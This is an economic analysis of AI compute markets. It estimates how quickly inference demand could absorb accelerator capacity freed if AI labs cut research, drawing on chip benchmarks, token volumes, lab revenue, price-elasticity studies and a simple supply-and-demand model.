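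Chips that move from research to serving customers will usually produce fewer tokens than before, because customers notice slow output. A lab can fill a chip with as many research attempts as it will hold and accept slow output on each. Nexithon Technologies gives an example from Vera Rubin, the generation Nvidia launched after Blackwell. With 1,536 requests at once, a rack wrote almost 49,000 tokens per second, but each user got only about 32 per second and often waited more than nine seconds for the first token. With five requests at once, each user got 161 tokens per second.

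The newest hardware does not appear to make the switch from training to serving harder. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports leading results for the same Vera Rubin rack in industry tests of pre-training, reinforcement learning and serving agents. Koparkar works for Nvidia, but the tests at least show that one machine can do all three jobs.

### What slows the switch

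Apart from memory, a few practical matters could delay inference on freed chips or make it less profitable.

Companies often build training sites where electricity is cheap, far from most users. This distance matters little for text. A signal in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a site 2,000 kilometers away adds about 20 milliseconds to a round trip. Nexithon Technologies gives half a second as an example target for the time to first token, and the added delay is negligible for an agent that works for an hour. Live voice is more sensitive to delay, and some customers have to keep their data in a particular country. In 2026 xAI leased out a data center it had built for its own models, so a company can find a tenant for a training site.

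If a training cluster served inference, the expensive network connecting its tens of thousands of chips would go mostly unused. A customer who needs one 72-chip rack won't pay extra for fast links to other racks, which lowers the rent an owner can get from inference. The owner could still convert the cluster, but one who expects training to recover might wait for a tenant who values the network.

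Software ties some models to particular chips. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* warns that a model designed for Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, might not make full use of AMD's GPUs or even Nvidia's own Blackwell chips, and that moving it may require changes to its software or configuration. The largest developers have mostly done this work already. Anthropic runs Claude on more than a million of Amazon's Trainium chips, according to Peake's *AI Chip Architectures*, and has arranged to use up to a million of Google's TPUs. A small company that has only used Nvidia chips is less likely to rent freed TPUs, even at a discount.

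Demand also varies over the day, and a company that serves users needs enough chips for the busiest hour. Suppose customers use 100 accelerators for half of the day and 50 for the other half. A quarter of the fleet's capacity is then idle, unless the operator finds other work or sells delayed answers at a discount. Research suits the quiet hours because it can run at any time. A lab that cuts research has less work to fill those hours, so freed chips may be busy in the afternoon and idle at night. Customers in other time zones and agents that work overnight would help.

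None of these obstacles looks likely to keep a modern chip out of use for long. Old chips with little memory are harder to put to use, and there are many of them. Epoch AI estimated that the GB200 and GB300 made up about 40 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. The other 60 percent includes older Nvidia chips, but also TPUs and other companies' chips.

### Chips designed for inference

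Chipmakers now sell hardware specifically for inference, which competes with converted training chips for the same customers.

Nvidia licensed technology from the startup Groq in December 2025 under a non-exclusive deal, according to CRN's *Nvidia Puts Groq LPU, Vera CPU And Bluefield-4 DPU* (2026). Peake puts the price at $20 billion. The resulting product, the Groq 3 LPX, is a rack of 256 chips, according to Nvidia. Each chip stores its data in 500 MB of very fast on-chip memory, which avoids most of the delay in decode. But the whole rack holds only 128 GB, by the figures in a daily.dev summary, so the parameters of Kimi K2.6 would fill four racks, with hardly any room left for caches.

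For this reason Nvidia designed the rack to work alongside its GPUs. The GPUs read the prompt, keep the key-value cache and do the part of decode that uses it, while the Groq chips do the rest of the arithmetic for each new token. Techzine's *Nvidia expands Vera Rubin with Groq 3 LPX for agents* reports that the rack is in full production, with Nebius, CoreWeave and SpaceX's AI division as the first customers. A company that buys the rack still needs GPUs, but Nvidia has paired it with its newest ones rather than the old H100s that a lab would be most willing to give up.

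Google now makes separate chips for training and inference. Until 2026, every generation of TPU used one design for both, according to Quartz (2026). Vahdat's *Our eighth generation TPUs* announced the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for inference. Google has since added the 8i Max for very long contexts and the 8tx for confidential inference, according to Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units*. The 8tx's name suggests that it is related to the training chip. If so, Google sees a use for training hardware in serving customers.

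Amazon's Trainium3, though named for training, also does well at inference. Faisal reports that it delivered up to 2.28 times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300 systems on the AgentX benchmark. EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026) describes a much narrower lead in one setup, where the GB300 produced its first token sooner. The results are a preview, and the comparison did not include Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin systems.

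Inference chips reduce the need to convert training chips to inference, and so do new general-purpose chips. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reports Nvidia's own measurement that Vera Rubin does up to 30 times as much agent work per megawatt as the GB300. The industry tests in November showed a gain of more than 10 times per watt over the previous generation. Even the smaller gain would give the owner of a data center with a fixed power supply a strong reason to replace old chips. An owner with spare power can keep the old chips running alongside the new ones.

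Some types of chip could go back to training more easily than others. GPUs and Trainium chips can, probably quickly if the owner has kept the cluster's network. Groq chips hold too little data to realistically train a large model, and sgopaluni's *Not all "AI Chips" do the same thing* describes them as designed mainly for inference. The TPU 8i is harder to classify, because earlier TPUs handled both training and inference but Google designed this one for serving. If inference comes to rely on chips like Groq's, a future lab that suddenly wanted to return to training would have fewer accelerators available.

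### How fast the capacity to run agents has grown

Analysts usually compare AI chips by operations per second. Because that measure captures little about memory, Epoch AI published an alternative, the Inference Performance Index, in November 2026. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) considers memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic speed. According to Nexithon Technologies, the index estimates how much of a fixed agent workload each kind of chip can do and expresses the result in GB300 equivalents.

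By this measure a GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100, although it performs only 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second. Capacity also depends on how Nvidia connects the chips. The GB300 and B300 use the same processor, but GB300s in racks of 72 have about 1.9 times the capacity per chip of B300s in servers of eight. These capacity estimates are modelled and depend on the workload Epoch AI chose, but the gap between the generations is also far above 2.5 times in the table above and the published benchmarks.

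Epoch AI then applied the index to its data on chip sales and found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in the year to mid-2026, while computing capacity grew 2.6 times (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). On average, each unit of computing capacity could therefore do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier, mainly because newer chips made up more of the total. Epoch AI expects the growth to slow. In May it had made a less favourable estimate, that inference capacity was growing 3.4 times a year, about as fast as computing capacity, and had found little difference between long and short prompts.

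The agent capacity released by a cut in research depends on which chips a lab gives up. Suppose a lab gives up 1,000 H100-equivalents, counted by arithmetic speed. If they are 1,000 actual H100s, they can do as much agent work as 40 GB300s. If they are 400 GB300s, they can do ten times as much. A lab would presumably give up its oldest chips first, so the cut would add less agent capacity than its size suggests.

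If running agents were the only use for chips, an H100 would rent for about 1/25 as much as a GB300. It would still do two fifths as much arithmetic when training a model, so old chips would be a bargain for training. Demand from chatbots, smaller models and recommender systems should keep H100 rents well above that level, but how far above depends on how much of the growth in demand comes from agents. If the split between research and serving had stayed constant, customers would have had to buy 4.6 times as much agent work in the year to mid-2026 to keep the larger fleet as busy as before. Absorbing any chips that labs gave up would have taken even more demand.

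## How fast is inference demand growing, and does it respond to price?

Inference demand grew very quickly in 2025 and 2026, but there is less evidence on how it responds to price, and that evidence gives less support to the idea that inference would easily absorb the capacity of cheap chips.

### Why each user needs more compute

Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled. Each user also needs more compute than before, because of reasoning models, agents and companies that run AI around the clock.

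A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before it answers. The user often sees only the answer, but the chips must also generate every hidden token in the slow decode phase. If a model writes 3,000 tokens of reasoning before a 300-token answer (made-up but plausible numbers), it does eleven times the decode work of the answer alone. Most companies that sell access to models charge by the token, with separate rates for the prompt and the output. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that reasoning tokens have the highest unit cost of any kind.

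An agent calls a model many times for one task. Each time it runs a test or opens a file, it sends the model the whole conversation again with the new result at the end. If an agent starts with 5,000 tokens of instructions and code and adds 1,000 tokens at each of 50 steps, the finished conversation is 55,000 tokens long, but the model has received about 1.5 million tokens of input. With 100 steps, the input would nearly quadruple. The key-value cache lets the chips skip most of this repeated processing.

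Companies also build AI into systems that run even when no one is at a keyboard. In the *Q2 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026), Google's chief executive reported that nearly 500 cloud customers had each processed more than a trillion tokens in the past year. A trillion tokens a year is an average of about 32,000 per second.

### A chat request and an hour of agent coding

Token use at Meta gives some idea of how much more compute agents need. Epoch AI reports that the company's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion input and output tokens in one month. That is about 700 million tokens per employee, or 4.2 million per working hour, assuming 21 eight-hour days.

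The average request on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can call hundreds of models, has about 6,000 input tokens and 800 output tokens. The average agentic coding request has about 25,000 input tokens, and Epoch AI assumes it has 1,000 output tokens. At that size, 4.2 million tokens an hour is about 160 requests, probably from several agents working at once. In a related calculation, Epoch AI assumes that 80 percent of an agent's input comes from the cache.

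| | One ordinary request | One hour of agent coding |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to the model | 1 | about 160 |
| Input tokens | 6,000 | about 4 million |
| Input tokens not in the cache | 6,000 | about 800,000 |
| Output tokens | 800 | about 160,000 |

The hour uses about 620 times as many tokens as the ordinary request. Excluding cached input, the ratio is about 140, which is probably closer to the difference in compute, although reading the cache also takes some compute.

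The comparison is rough and could be off in either direction. Meta's average includes people who write no code, and some of its agents presumably ran overnight. The OpenRouter average includes coding requests, so an ordinary chat question is shorter than 6,000 tokens. Agent requests can be much longer, with a median of 142,000 input tokens in SemiAnalysis' AgentX benchmark.

### Token volumes

Google publishes the longest record of token volume. Pichai (2026) reported in *I/O 2026* that all of Google's products together processed 9.7 trillion tokens a month in 2024, about 480 trillion in 2025 and over 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026. The monthly total grew about 50-fold in the first year and 7-fold in the second.

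Google also reports how many tokens its customers use through its API, the interface that lets other companies' software call its models.

| Reported for | Tokens per minute | Change from the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 7 billion | |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 10 billion | 43% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 16 billion | 60% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 22 billion | 38% |
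| Third quarter of 2026 | nearly 32 billion | about 40% |

The figures amount to growth of about 4.6 times in a year. They come from Google's earnings calls, including its *Q1 2026 earnings call*, and for the latest quarter from Rijo (2026), *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says*. In May 2026 the API was handling 19 billion tokens a minute, or roughly 0.8 quadrillion a month, which was only a quarter of Google's total. Most of the rest went to Google's own products, such as the AI summaries in its search engine, which most people use for free.

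Tokens served can understate demand when capacity is short. Pichai said in July that Google was still short of capacity, and Tunguz's *There's not enough AI* quotes Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, as expecting a shortage through 2026 and 2027. If they are right, customers would have used more tokens if they could, and growth in tokens served partly reflects how fast companies installed chips. Both executives were defending very large spending plans, so they had a reason to stress the shortage.

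Epoch AI estimated in May that token use was growing about 10 times a year and the capacity to serve it 3.4 times, and concluded that a shortage was probably close. Later figures make the gap look smaller. Google's total token use had grown 7-fold, and its API traffic grew 4.6-fold in the year to the third quarter. Li found that the world's capacity to run agents also grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. The two 4.6-fold figures match by coincidence, and Google isn't the whole market. But use by customers of one of the largest providers was not growing faster than agent capacity by anything close to a factor of three.

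The level of demand is also puzzling. The firm Exponential View estimates that all providers together process 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion per second. If one token in nine is output, Epoch AI's ratio for general use, that makes 560 million output tokens per second. Epoch AI estimates that the Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could generate 20 billion per second at that ratio, so all the world's traffic would have occupied under 3 percent of them.

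Yet providers say they are short of chips. Several things could explain this. Many of those chips were doing research or waiting for installation. Commercial models may be larger than Kimi K2.6, the model Epoch AI used, and operators keep spare capacity for busy hours. Agent sessions are also far more demanding than the average request. Even so, token totals alone don't prove a shortage.

### Revenue

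*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) tracks the run rates of OpenAI and Anthropic, meaning their recent revenue extrapolated to a full year. OpenAI's rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to more than $40 billion a year later. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, more than tripled to about $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July. The two companies' combined revenue tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and grew another 3.5-fold by August 2026, to a run rate of $105 billion.

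Anthropic's revenue growth then slowed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, 45 percent more than in the second quarter. Anthropic's first-half total of $16.3 billion implies that second-quarter revenue was about two and a half times the first quarter's.

Growth of 45 percent a quarter would still more than quadruple revenue in a year. But $16.8 billion a quarter is $67 billion a year, barely above the run rate reported for the end of July. If both figures are right, Anthropic grew quickly until July and then very little in August and September.

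Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slowdown to a temporary decline in its models' quality relative to rivals', customers' concerns about how long it keeps data from its Fable model, and possibly a seasonal dip. He expects growth to pick up. If customers mainly moved to OpenAI, their requests still need chips, so the slowdown is weak evidence about total demand. Google's API traffic grew by about 40 percent in the same quarter.

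### Why tokens, revenue and compute disagree

A token can take very little compute or a lot. Google counts a search summary from a small model and a line of code from its best model in the same units, and agents inflate the total further because the same input is counted each time they resend it. Token counts can therefore grow much faster than the number of chips that produce them.

Revenue depends on prices and accounting. When a customer buys tokens through a cloud company, OpenAI records only its share of the payment, while Anthropic records the full amount, so the gap between their run rates overstates the gap in their sales. Revenue can also grow because a company earns more per chip, as happened when Anthropic's monthly revenue rose sevenfold while its cost of serving customers only doubled.

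That doubling is the closest thing to a direct measure of how much compute Anthropic's customers use, and it is far smaller than any of the growth rates for tokens or revenue. It understates growth in computing work because newer chips do more computing per dollar.

### How much does use respond to price?

The price elasticity of AI use is hard to estimate because the best models are both the most expensive and among the most popular. A simple plot of use against price would therefore make customers seem barely sensitive to price.

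*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, contains a plot of this kind. Across models, a 10 percent lower price goes with only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use, an elasticity of 0.05 to 0.07. For example, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 is used slightly more than Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, at about 13 times the price. The two models do different jobs, so this comparison doesn't show that Anthropic could have raised Sonnet's price 13-fold without losing customers.

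Demirer, Fradkin, Tadelis and Peng, economists at MIT, Boston University, Amazon and Microsoft, tried to remove this bias by looking only at open-weight models, which several companies host at different prices. If one host cuts its price, the model itself is unchanged, so the extra traffic probably comes from the price. They collected daily prices and token counts from OpenRouter's website and ran regressions on 32,539 observations, each covering one model at one host on one day. All the regressions controlled for the host's speed, its delay before the first token, and the longest prompt it accepts.

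| What else the regression holds fixed | Elasticity |
|---|---|
| The date | 0.55 |
| The date and the model | 1.08 |
| The model on each date, and each pairing of model and host | 1.11 |

Demirer and colleagues prefer the last estimate. Its standard error is 0.22, so the usual 95 percent range runs from about 0.7 to 1.5.

Even an elasticity of 1.11 is too high for estimating how much of the freed compute inference would absorb. Much of the traffic a host gains by cutting its price comes from other hosts of the same model, or from other models, and this switching adds nothing to total use. Some of it is automatic, because OpenRouter can choose the host for the customer and is more likely to pick a cheap one. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the elasticity of the whole market is substantially smaller than their estimates.

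The data also provide little information about the customers who matter most. They cover developers who pay by the token, not people with monthly subscriptions, and they leave out the leading labs' closed models. Weighted by use, closed models changed price in 0.9 percent of weekly observations, compared with 10.5 percent for open-weight models, so closed models offer hardly any price variation from which to measure how demand responds.

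In the earlier case, the five largest labs halve their research and inference has to grow by 18 percent. With an elasticity of 1.11, that growth requires the price to fall by about 14 percent, or by more if the market as a whole responds less. The figure from *State of AI* would require a fall of more than 90 percent, which is another reason not to read it as a demand curve.

These calculations assume that a fall in chip rents lowers token prices by the same percentage. That is roughly true for a company that hosts an open-weight model near cost, but it may not be for a lab with a high margin. If serving costs are 15 percent of Anthropic's revenue, halving its chip costs and passing on the full savings would cut its prices by 7.5 percent. At an elasticity of 1.11, use would grow by about 9 percent.

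A lab in that position could fill idle chips only by also cutting its margin. It may well do so, since a chip it has already paid for costs little to run, but cheap chips would not automatically lead to cheap tokens. Unserved customers are a much easier source of demand, because a lab can sell to them without changing its price.

### Does cheaper AI raise total spending?

Investors and executives often say that inference demand responds to price, and call this the Jevons paradox, after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would make Britain burn more coal. They argue that when an AI task needs less compute, people will find so many more tasks that total compute use rises.

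A lower price raises total spending on inference only if the price elasticity of demand, ε, is greater than one. Spending is *p* × *D*(*p*), where *p* is the price and *D*(*p*) is the amount people use. If ε is constant, *D* is proportional to *p*^(−ε), so spending is proportional to *p*^(1−ε). Halving the price raises spending by 8 percent if ε is 1.11, doubles it if ε is 2, and reduces it by 27 percent if ε is 0.55. In a competitive market, where the price follows the cost of compute, total compute rises and falls with spending.

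Demirer and colleagues see their results as evidence against the Jevons paradox in the short run, because the price elasticity for the whole market is probably below one. If so, better software would reduce the number of chips customers need until demand grew for other reasons, and would add to any surplus from a research cut. Inference demand doesn't need an elasticity above one to absorb the freed compute.

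Demirer and colleagues leave open how demand responds to price in the long run, since firms may need years to work out how to use AI. Past growth seems at first to support the paradox. They find that the lowest price of a model as good as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years, while the combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic rose about 14-fold between the start of 2024 and the start of 2026. If the fall in price caused all of that growth, the long-run elasticity would be about 1.4.

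That number is unreliable, however. Some of the growth came from people first hearing about AI or from employers buying subscriptions, which would have happened even at constant prices. Most customers also did not buy the cheapest GPT-4-class model. The average price that OpenRouter customers paid stayed roughly flat in 2025, at around $1 per million input tokens and $2 to $4 per million output tokens, because they kept moving to better models.

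In 2026 some of the best models became more expensive. Tunguz reports that Anthropic launched Fable 5 at $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of Opus 5. Customers have responded to quality as much as to price.

This matters because a cut in research would slow the arrival of better models. You and Bye ask how much of the labs' growth comes from progress and how much from diffusion, meaning more people adopting what already exists. They note that growth took off around the release of Claude Opus 4.5, when coding agents became good enough for many developers, and that it might settle down as it did after the launch of ChatGPT. They expect revenue would keep growing for a while even if progress stopped tomorrow.

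Demirer and colleagues found that total use on OpenRouter rarely jumped above its trend when a major model came out, with the exception of xAI's Grok Code Fast 1. This is consistent with a large role for diffusion, but a new model may take months to change how companies work, and their method could not detect such a delayed effect. If diffusion is the main driver, demand would keep filling chips after research was cut, but if progress is, the cut would remove some of the demand needed to absorb them.

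### Customers who balk at the bill

By mid-2026 some companies thought they were spending too much on AI, a phase that Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* describes as "sticker shock." An AI consultant told Axios about a client that had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. In a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, 40 percent reported cost savings from AI below 10 percent. OpenAI's Altman called corporate worry about costs the fairest criticism of AI so far.

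Savings are only one reason to buy AI, and a firm that uses it to write more software with the same staff might report no savings. Google's Pichai said in May that many companies had already used up their token budgets for the year. He was selling a cheaper model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and calculated that a company processing a trillion tokens a day could save over $1 billion a year by moving 80 percent of its work from other leading models to Flash.

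A company that follows this advice may use as many tokens as before, or more, on fewer chips. So resistance to high bills could reduce demand for compute without reducing token counts. The lower cost might also lead to new uses that were too expensive before, in which case whether demand for chips rises or falls depends on the elasticity.

People who use a service for free, or for a flat $20 a month, have no reason to use less when chips are scarce, so companies ration it. Anthropic has reduced quotas at busy times and encouraged customers to work at quieter ones. If it had spare chips, it could loosen the quotas, and people who had been hitting their limits would probably use the capacity at once. That would keep the chips off the rental market, but the company would earn little or nothing directly from the extra use, so it would need other income to keep paying for the chips.

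### Who would employ the agents?

The largest possible new source of demand is agents that do office work in general. Epoch AI estimated in October that the memory shipped through 2027 would be enough to run between 33 and 171 million agents at once on the best current models, counting each continuously running session as one agent. Li and Bye (2026) explain the method in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*. High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory attached to accelerators, limits how many chips the industry can make, so Epoch AI projected shipments for 2025 to 2027 and converted them into GB300-equivalents. It then multiplied by the number of agents each chip could run.

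Because agents can run around the clock, they would work as many hours a week as about 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The United States has around 100 million knowledge workers. On a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents, 11 to 58 times as many as on the more expensive model. That ratio also roughly indicates how much compute a customer could save by switching.

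Software engineers are the heaviest users of these agents today. Epoch AI estimates that the average Meta employee uses about 1 million output tokens a day. A single agent running at 35 tokens per second, the slowest speed Epoch AI thinks users accept, produces that many in eight hours, so the average employee uses the equivalent of about a third of an agent running nonstop.

Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day on AI, which buys about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7, enough to keep 1.7 agents running nonstop. In a 2025 survey by the programmers' site Stack Overflow, 47 percent of respondents used AI daily. If that share is typical of the world's roughly 30 million software engineers, about 14 million of them use AI daily. They would keep 5 million agents running nonstop at Meta's rate and 23 million at Apple's limit.

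That is well short of 33 to 171 million, but much of the hardware will not serve paying customers. Li and Bye conservatively assume that only a fifth of it will, which leaves 7 to 34 million agents. Engineers could use nearly that many. If a cut in research raised the share to two fifths, customers would need work for 13 to 68 million agents, and most of the added demand would have to come from other occupations.

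I probably undercount the agents engineers would need, because a session also spends time waiting for tests to finish, and faster models write more than 35 tokens per second. I also assume that every engineer who uses AI daily will use it as heavily as people at two of the richest companies in the world.

Finding enough money to pay for inference is harder than finding enough work for it. Giving 14 million engineers $300 of inference a day for 250 working days would cost about $1.06 trillion a year. Li and Bye project that the leading developers' annual revenue will reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 if it keeps growing fivefold a year. But the fifth of the hardware set aside for customers would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year at current API prices. If customers had only the projected $1 trillion to spend, prices would have to fall for the rest of the tokens to sell.

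To close the gap between compute supply and demand, token prices would have to fall by 58 to 78 percent at an elasticity of 1.11, or by 38 to 57 percent at an elasticity of 2. Software improvements usually lower token prices for a given quality quickly, so chip rents need not fall as far. The gap exists before any lab cuts its research, and chips freed by a cut would widen it.

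## How long would absorption take?

How long absorption would take depends on how fast customers' needs grow compared with the supply of chips. The author's own small model illustrates this with round numbers close to the evidence, and is not a forecast.

### A race between customers and deliveries

Set the world's AI computing capacity at the moment of the cut to 1, with every accelerator busy. Research uses a share *r* of it and inference uses the rest. Labs then cut research by a fraction *c* and hold it at the lower level. Each year, capacity grows by a factor *K*, and the compute that customers want for inference at the old price grows by a factor *G*. The surplus is gone at the first time *t*, in years, when

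(1 − *r*) × *G*^*t* + (1 − *c*) × *r* ≥ *K*^*t*

The left side is the compute that inference and research want, and the right side is the capacity available.

Suppose *r* is 0.25, about the share of the world's AI compute that the five largest labs use for research, and labs halve their research compute (*c* = 0.5). Research falls from 0.25 to 0.125, so inference has to grow from 0.75 to 0.875, a factor of 1.167. If demand triples every year and no new chips arrive (*K* = 1), this takes ln 1.167 / ln 3 = 0.14 years, or about seven weeks. If *r* is 0.5, closer to the split inside a single lab, inference has to grow by half, which takes about four and a half months.

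But new chips keep arriving, and inference has to absorb those too. The table compares three assumptions about deliveries. If capacity grew 2.5-fold in the year before the cut, it rose from 0.4 to 1, so deliveries added 0.6. In the middle rows, deliveries stay at 0.6 a year. In the last two, they grow fast enough that capacity keeps multiplying by 2.5 each year.

| Chips arriving after the cut | Yearly growth in inference demand | Time if *r* = 0.25 | Time if *r* = 0.5 |
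|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 times | 7 weeks | 4½ months |
| None | 2 times | under 3 months | 7 months |
| As many as the year before | 3 times | 4 months | 10 months |
| As many as the year before | 2 times | 11 months | 1.9 years |
| Capacity grows 2.5 times a year | 3 times | 1.4 years | 3.8 years |
| Capacity grows 2.5 times a year | 2 times | never | never |

Deliveries already on order can therefore matter more than the size of the cut. With *r* at 0.25, if labs stopped research and no new chips arrived, inference would fill the gap in about three months. If labs only halved research but capacity kept growing 2.5-fold a year, filling the gap would take more than five times as long. A year of unchanged deliveries adds 0.6 of current capacity, almost five times the 0.125 that halving research frees.

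When capacity grows 2.5-fold a year and demand threefold, the size of the cut has little effect on how long the surplus lasts. With *r* at 0.25, the surplus clears in 1.1 years after a cut of a tenth, 1.4 years after a cut of half, and 1.6 years after a complete stop. A larger cut does leave much more compute idle. A cut of a tenth never leaves more than about 4 percent of capacity unused, while a complete stop leaves 25 percent unused at the start.

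The surplus from the small cut lasts so long because the model holds research flat afterwards, so none of the new capacity goes to research. If labs halved research and then let it grow in line with capacity, the surplus would last about 10 months instead of 1.4 years. With *r* at 0.5, it would last 2.2 years instead of 3.8.

The results are also very sensitive to the gap between *G* and *K*. If demand grew fourfold a year instead of threefold, the 1.4-year estimate would fall to five months and the 3.8-year estimate to 1.3 years.

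### What if the price falls?

The times above are based on owners keeping the old price and leaving chips idle until demand catches up. In practice, owners would probably lower the price until customers took the chips. In the case with *r* at 0.25 and research halved, inference must immediately use 1.167 times as much compute as before. By the same elasticity formula as before, the price falls to 1.167^(−1/ε) of its old level, a drop of about 27 percent if ε is 0.5, 14 percent if it is 1, and 7 percent if it is 2. The evidence suggests that the whole market's short-run elasticity is at the lower end of this range, so the larger price drops are more likely.

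After that, the price also depends on how fast demand grows relative to capacity. If the elasticity is 1, capacity grows 2.5-fold and demand grows threefold, the 14 percent discount shrinks to 5 percent after a year. If *r* is 0.5, the price falls by a third and is still a third below its old level a year later, so it stays low long enough for a big training run.

A surplus that "never" clears can have only a moderate effect on the price of compute. With *r* at 0.25, demand doubling each year and an elasticity of 1, the price would be 37 percent below its old level after one year and 51 percent below after two. If chips give 30 percent more computing for the money each year, compute already gets about 23 percent cheaper annually. Compared with that trend, the price would be about 18 percent low after one year and 17 percent low after two. With an elasticity of 0.5, it would be about half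 the trend price after a year, so a weak customer response to lower prices would reduce the price more than the lasting surplus would.

### How fast does capacity grow?

The value of 2.5 for *K* comes from chip sales. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. This is the growth rate of additions to the stock, while *K* is the growth rate of the whole stock. But if additions keep growing at a steady rate, the stock eventually grows at the same rate, because recent deliveries make up most of it. The stock's growth has been approaching that rate. Epoch AI estimated that the stock tripled in 2025, and it grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026.

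Epoch AI saw some signs of a further slowdown in additions, but they were not statistically significant and may only have reflected the wait for Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, which have since gone on sale. Nvidia reported data center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, up 110 percent in a year. Vera Rubin contributed $20 billion of sales, according to Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. Shipments of Google's TPUs are growing even faster. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped 2 million H100e in the third quarter, twice as much as in the previous quarter and a tenth of all the compute chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025.

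Spending plans point to slightly lower growth. Stewart reports that the largest cloud companies' capital expenditure is on course for $770 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027, an increase of at least 30 percent. If chips also become 30 percent more cost-effective, additions grow about 1.7-fold and the stock roughly doubles. With *K* at 2, the 1.4 years in the table would fall to about six months. Growth could be higher, since $1 trillion is a lower bound and the companies' capital expenditure has recently grown by about 70 percent a year.

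### How far ahead are deliveries fixed?

A cut in research would reduce future orders, but it could not quickly stop the chips already on their way, some of which have left the factory. At the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold at least 4 million H100e that were not yet running. Even if every customer had stopped ordering that day, those chips would have added at least 25 percent to capacity. Halving research frees half that much when *r* is 0.25.

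Nvidia has also made commitments to suppliers for chips that have not yet been made. Nvidia's *Q3FY26 CFO Commentary* listed $50.3 billion of supply-related commitments in the autumn of 2025, partly to secure components with long lead times. A year later, Shilov reports, Nvidia's commitments to suppliers had risen to $390 billion, or $540 billion for suppliers and customers together. The $50.3 billion and $390 billion figures may not cover exactly the same categories. If the whole $390 billion is for components and manufacturing, it equals more than three years of Nvidia's cost of sales at the latest quarter's rate, or around two years if sales grow as the company expects. If Nvidia has to pay for the parts anyway, it has a reason to sell the chips more cheaply rather than leave them unmade.

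Nvidia has also signed agreements with Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics to expand production of substrates, the bases on which manufacturers mount chips. Such capacity could keep adding to supply after current orders run out.

In August, Nvidia gave its first forecast for a full year ahead, expecting revenue to grow 70 percent in fiscal 2028, the year to January 2028, where analysts had expected 44 percent (Gerut, *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast*, 2026). SiliconANGLE's *Five thoughts on Nvidia's quarter* (2026) explains that supply determined the 70 percent figure and that customers' forecasts pointed to a doubling. Manufacturing Dive reports shortages ranging from high-speed memory to data centers under construction. Nvidia later raised the forecast to about 75 percent, and its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, repeated it on December 1 (EconoTimes, *Nvidia CFO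 Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang's Return*, 2026).

These statements come from a seller, and customers can scale back their forecasts. But if demand exceeds supply by that much, the first cancellations would only shorten the queue. Nvidia could deliver the same number of chips to the remaining buyers, and *K* would hardly change.

Kress also puts the major frontier labs at about 15 percent of data center revenue in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Projects 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue Growth* (2026). Most chips on order are therefore for other customers, although cloud companies presumably buy many of them to rent to the labs. The cloud industry's backlog of signed contracts reached $2.5 trillion in November, up from about $2 trillion three months earlier.

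SiliconANGLE's *Forecasting the AI bubble* (2026) distinguishes equipment that suppliers can deliver within quarters from the sites and power needed to run it, which can take years. It gives the example of Oracle, which had $638 billion of contracted future revenue but expected only about 12 percent of it, or $77 billion, within twelve months.

Slow construction would spread the arriving capacity over a longer period, so *K* would be lower at first and inference would have more time to catch up. The same article forecasts shortages through 2027 and the highest risk of a surplus in 2028 and 2029, when enough memory, packaging and power should be available. Inference could therefore absorb the compute freed by a given cut in research within months in 2027, but take years to absorb it in 2029.

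### How fast does demand for compute grow?

The most useful evidence for *G* is Anthropic's monthly cost of serving customers, which roughly doubled between 2025 and the first half of 2026. The midpoints of those periods are nine months apart, so the cost grew by a factor of 2.2 to 2.9 per year. Adding 30 percent for better chips gives a factor of 2.8 to 3.8 per year for compute, which is why *G* is set at 3.

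However, Anthropic is one of the fastest-growing customers. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth of Anthropic's total compute spending, including research, at fourfold a year. Inference in the model also includes recommender systems, and there is no reason to think their compute use triples every year. Growth across the whole market could easily be closer to twofold a year.

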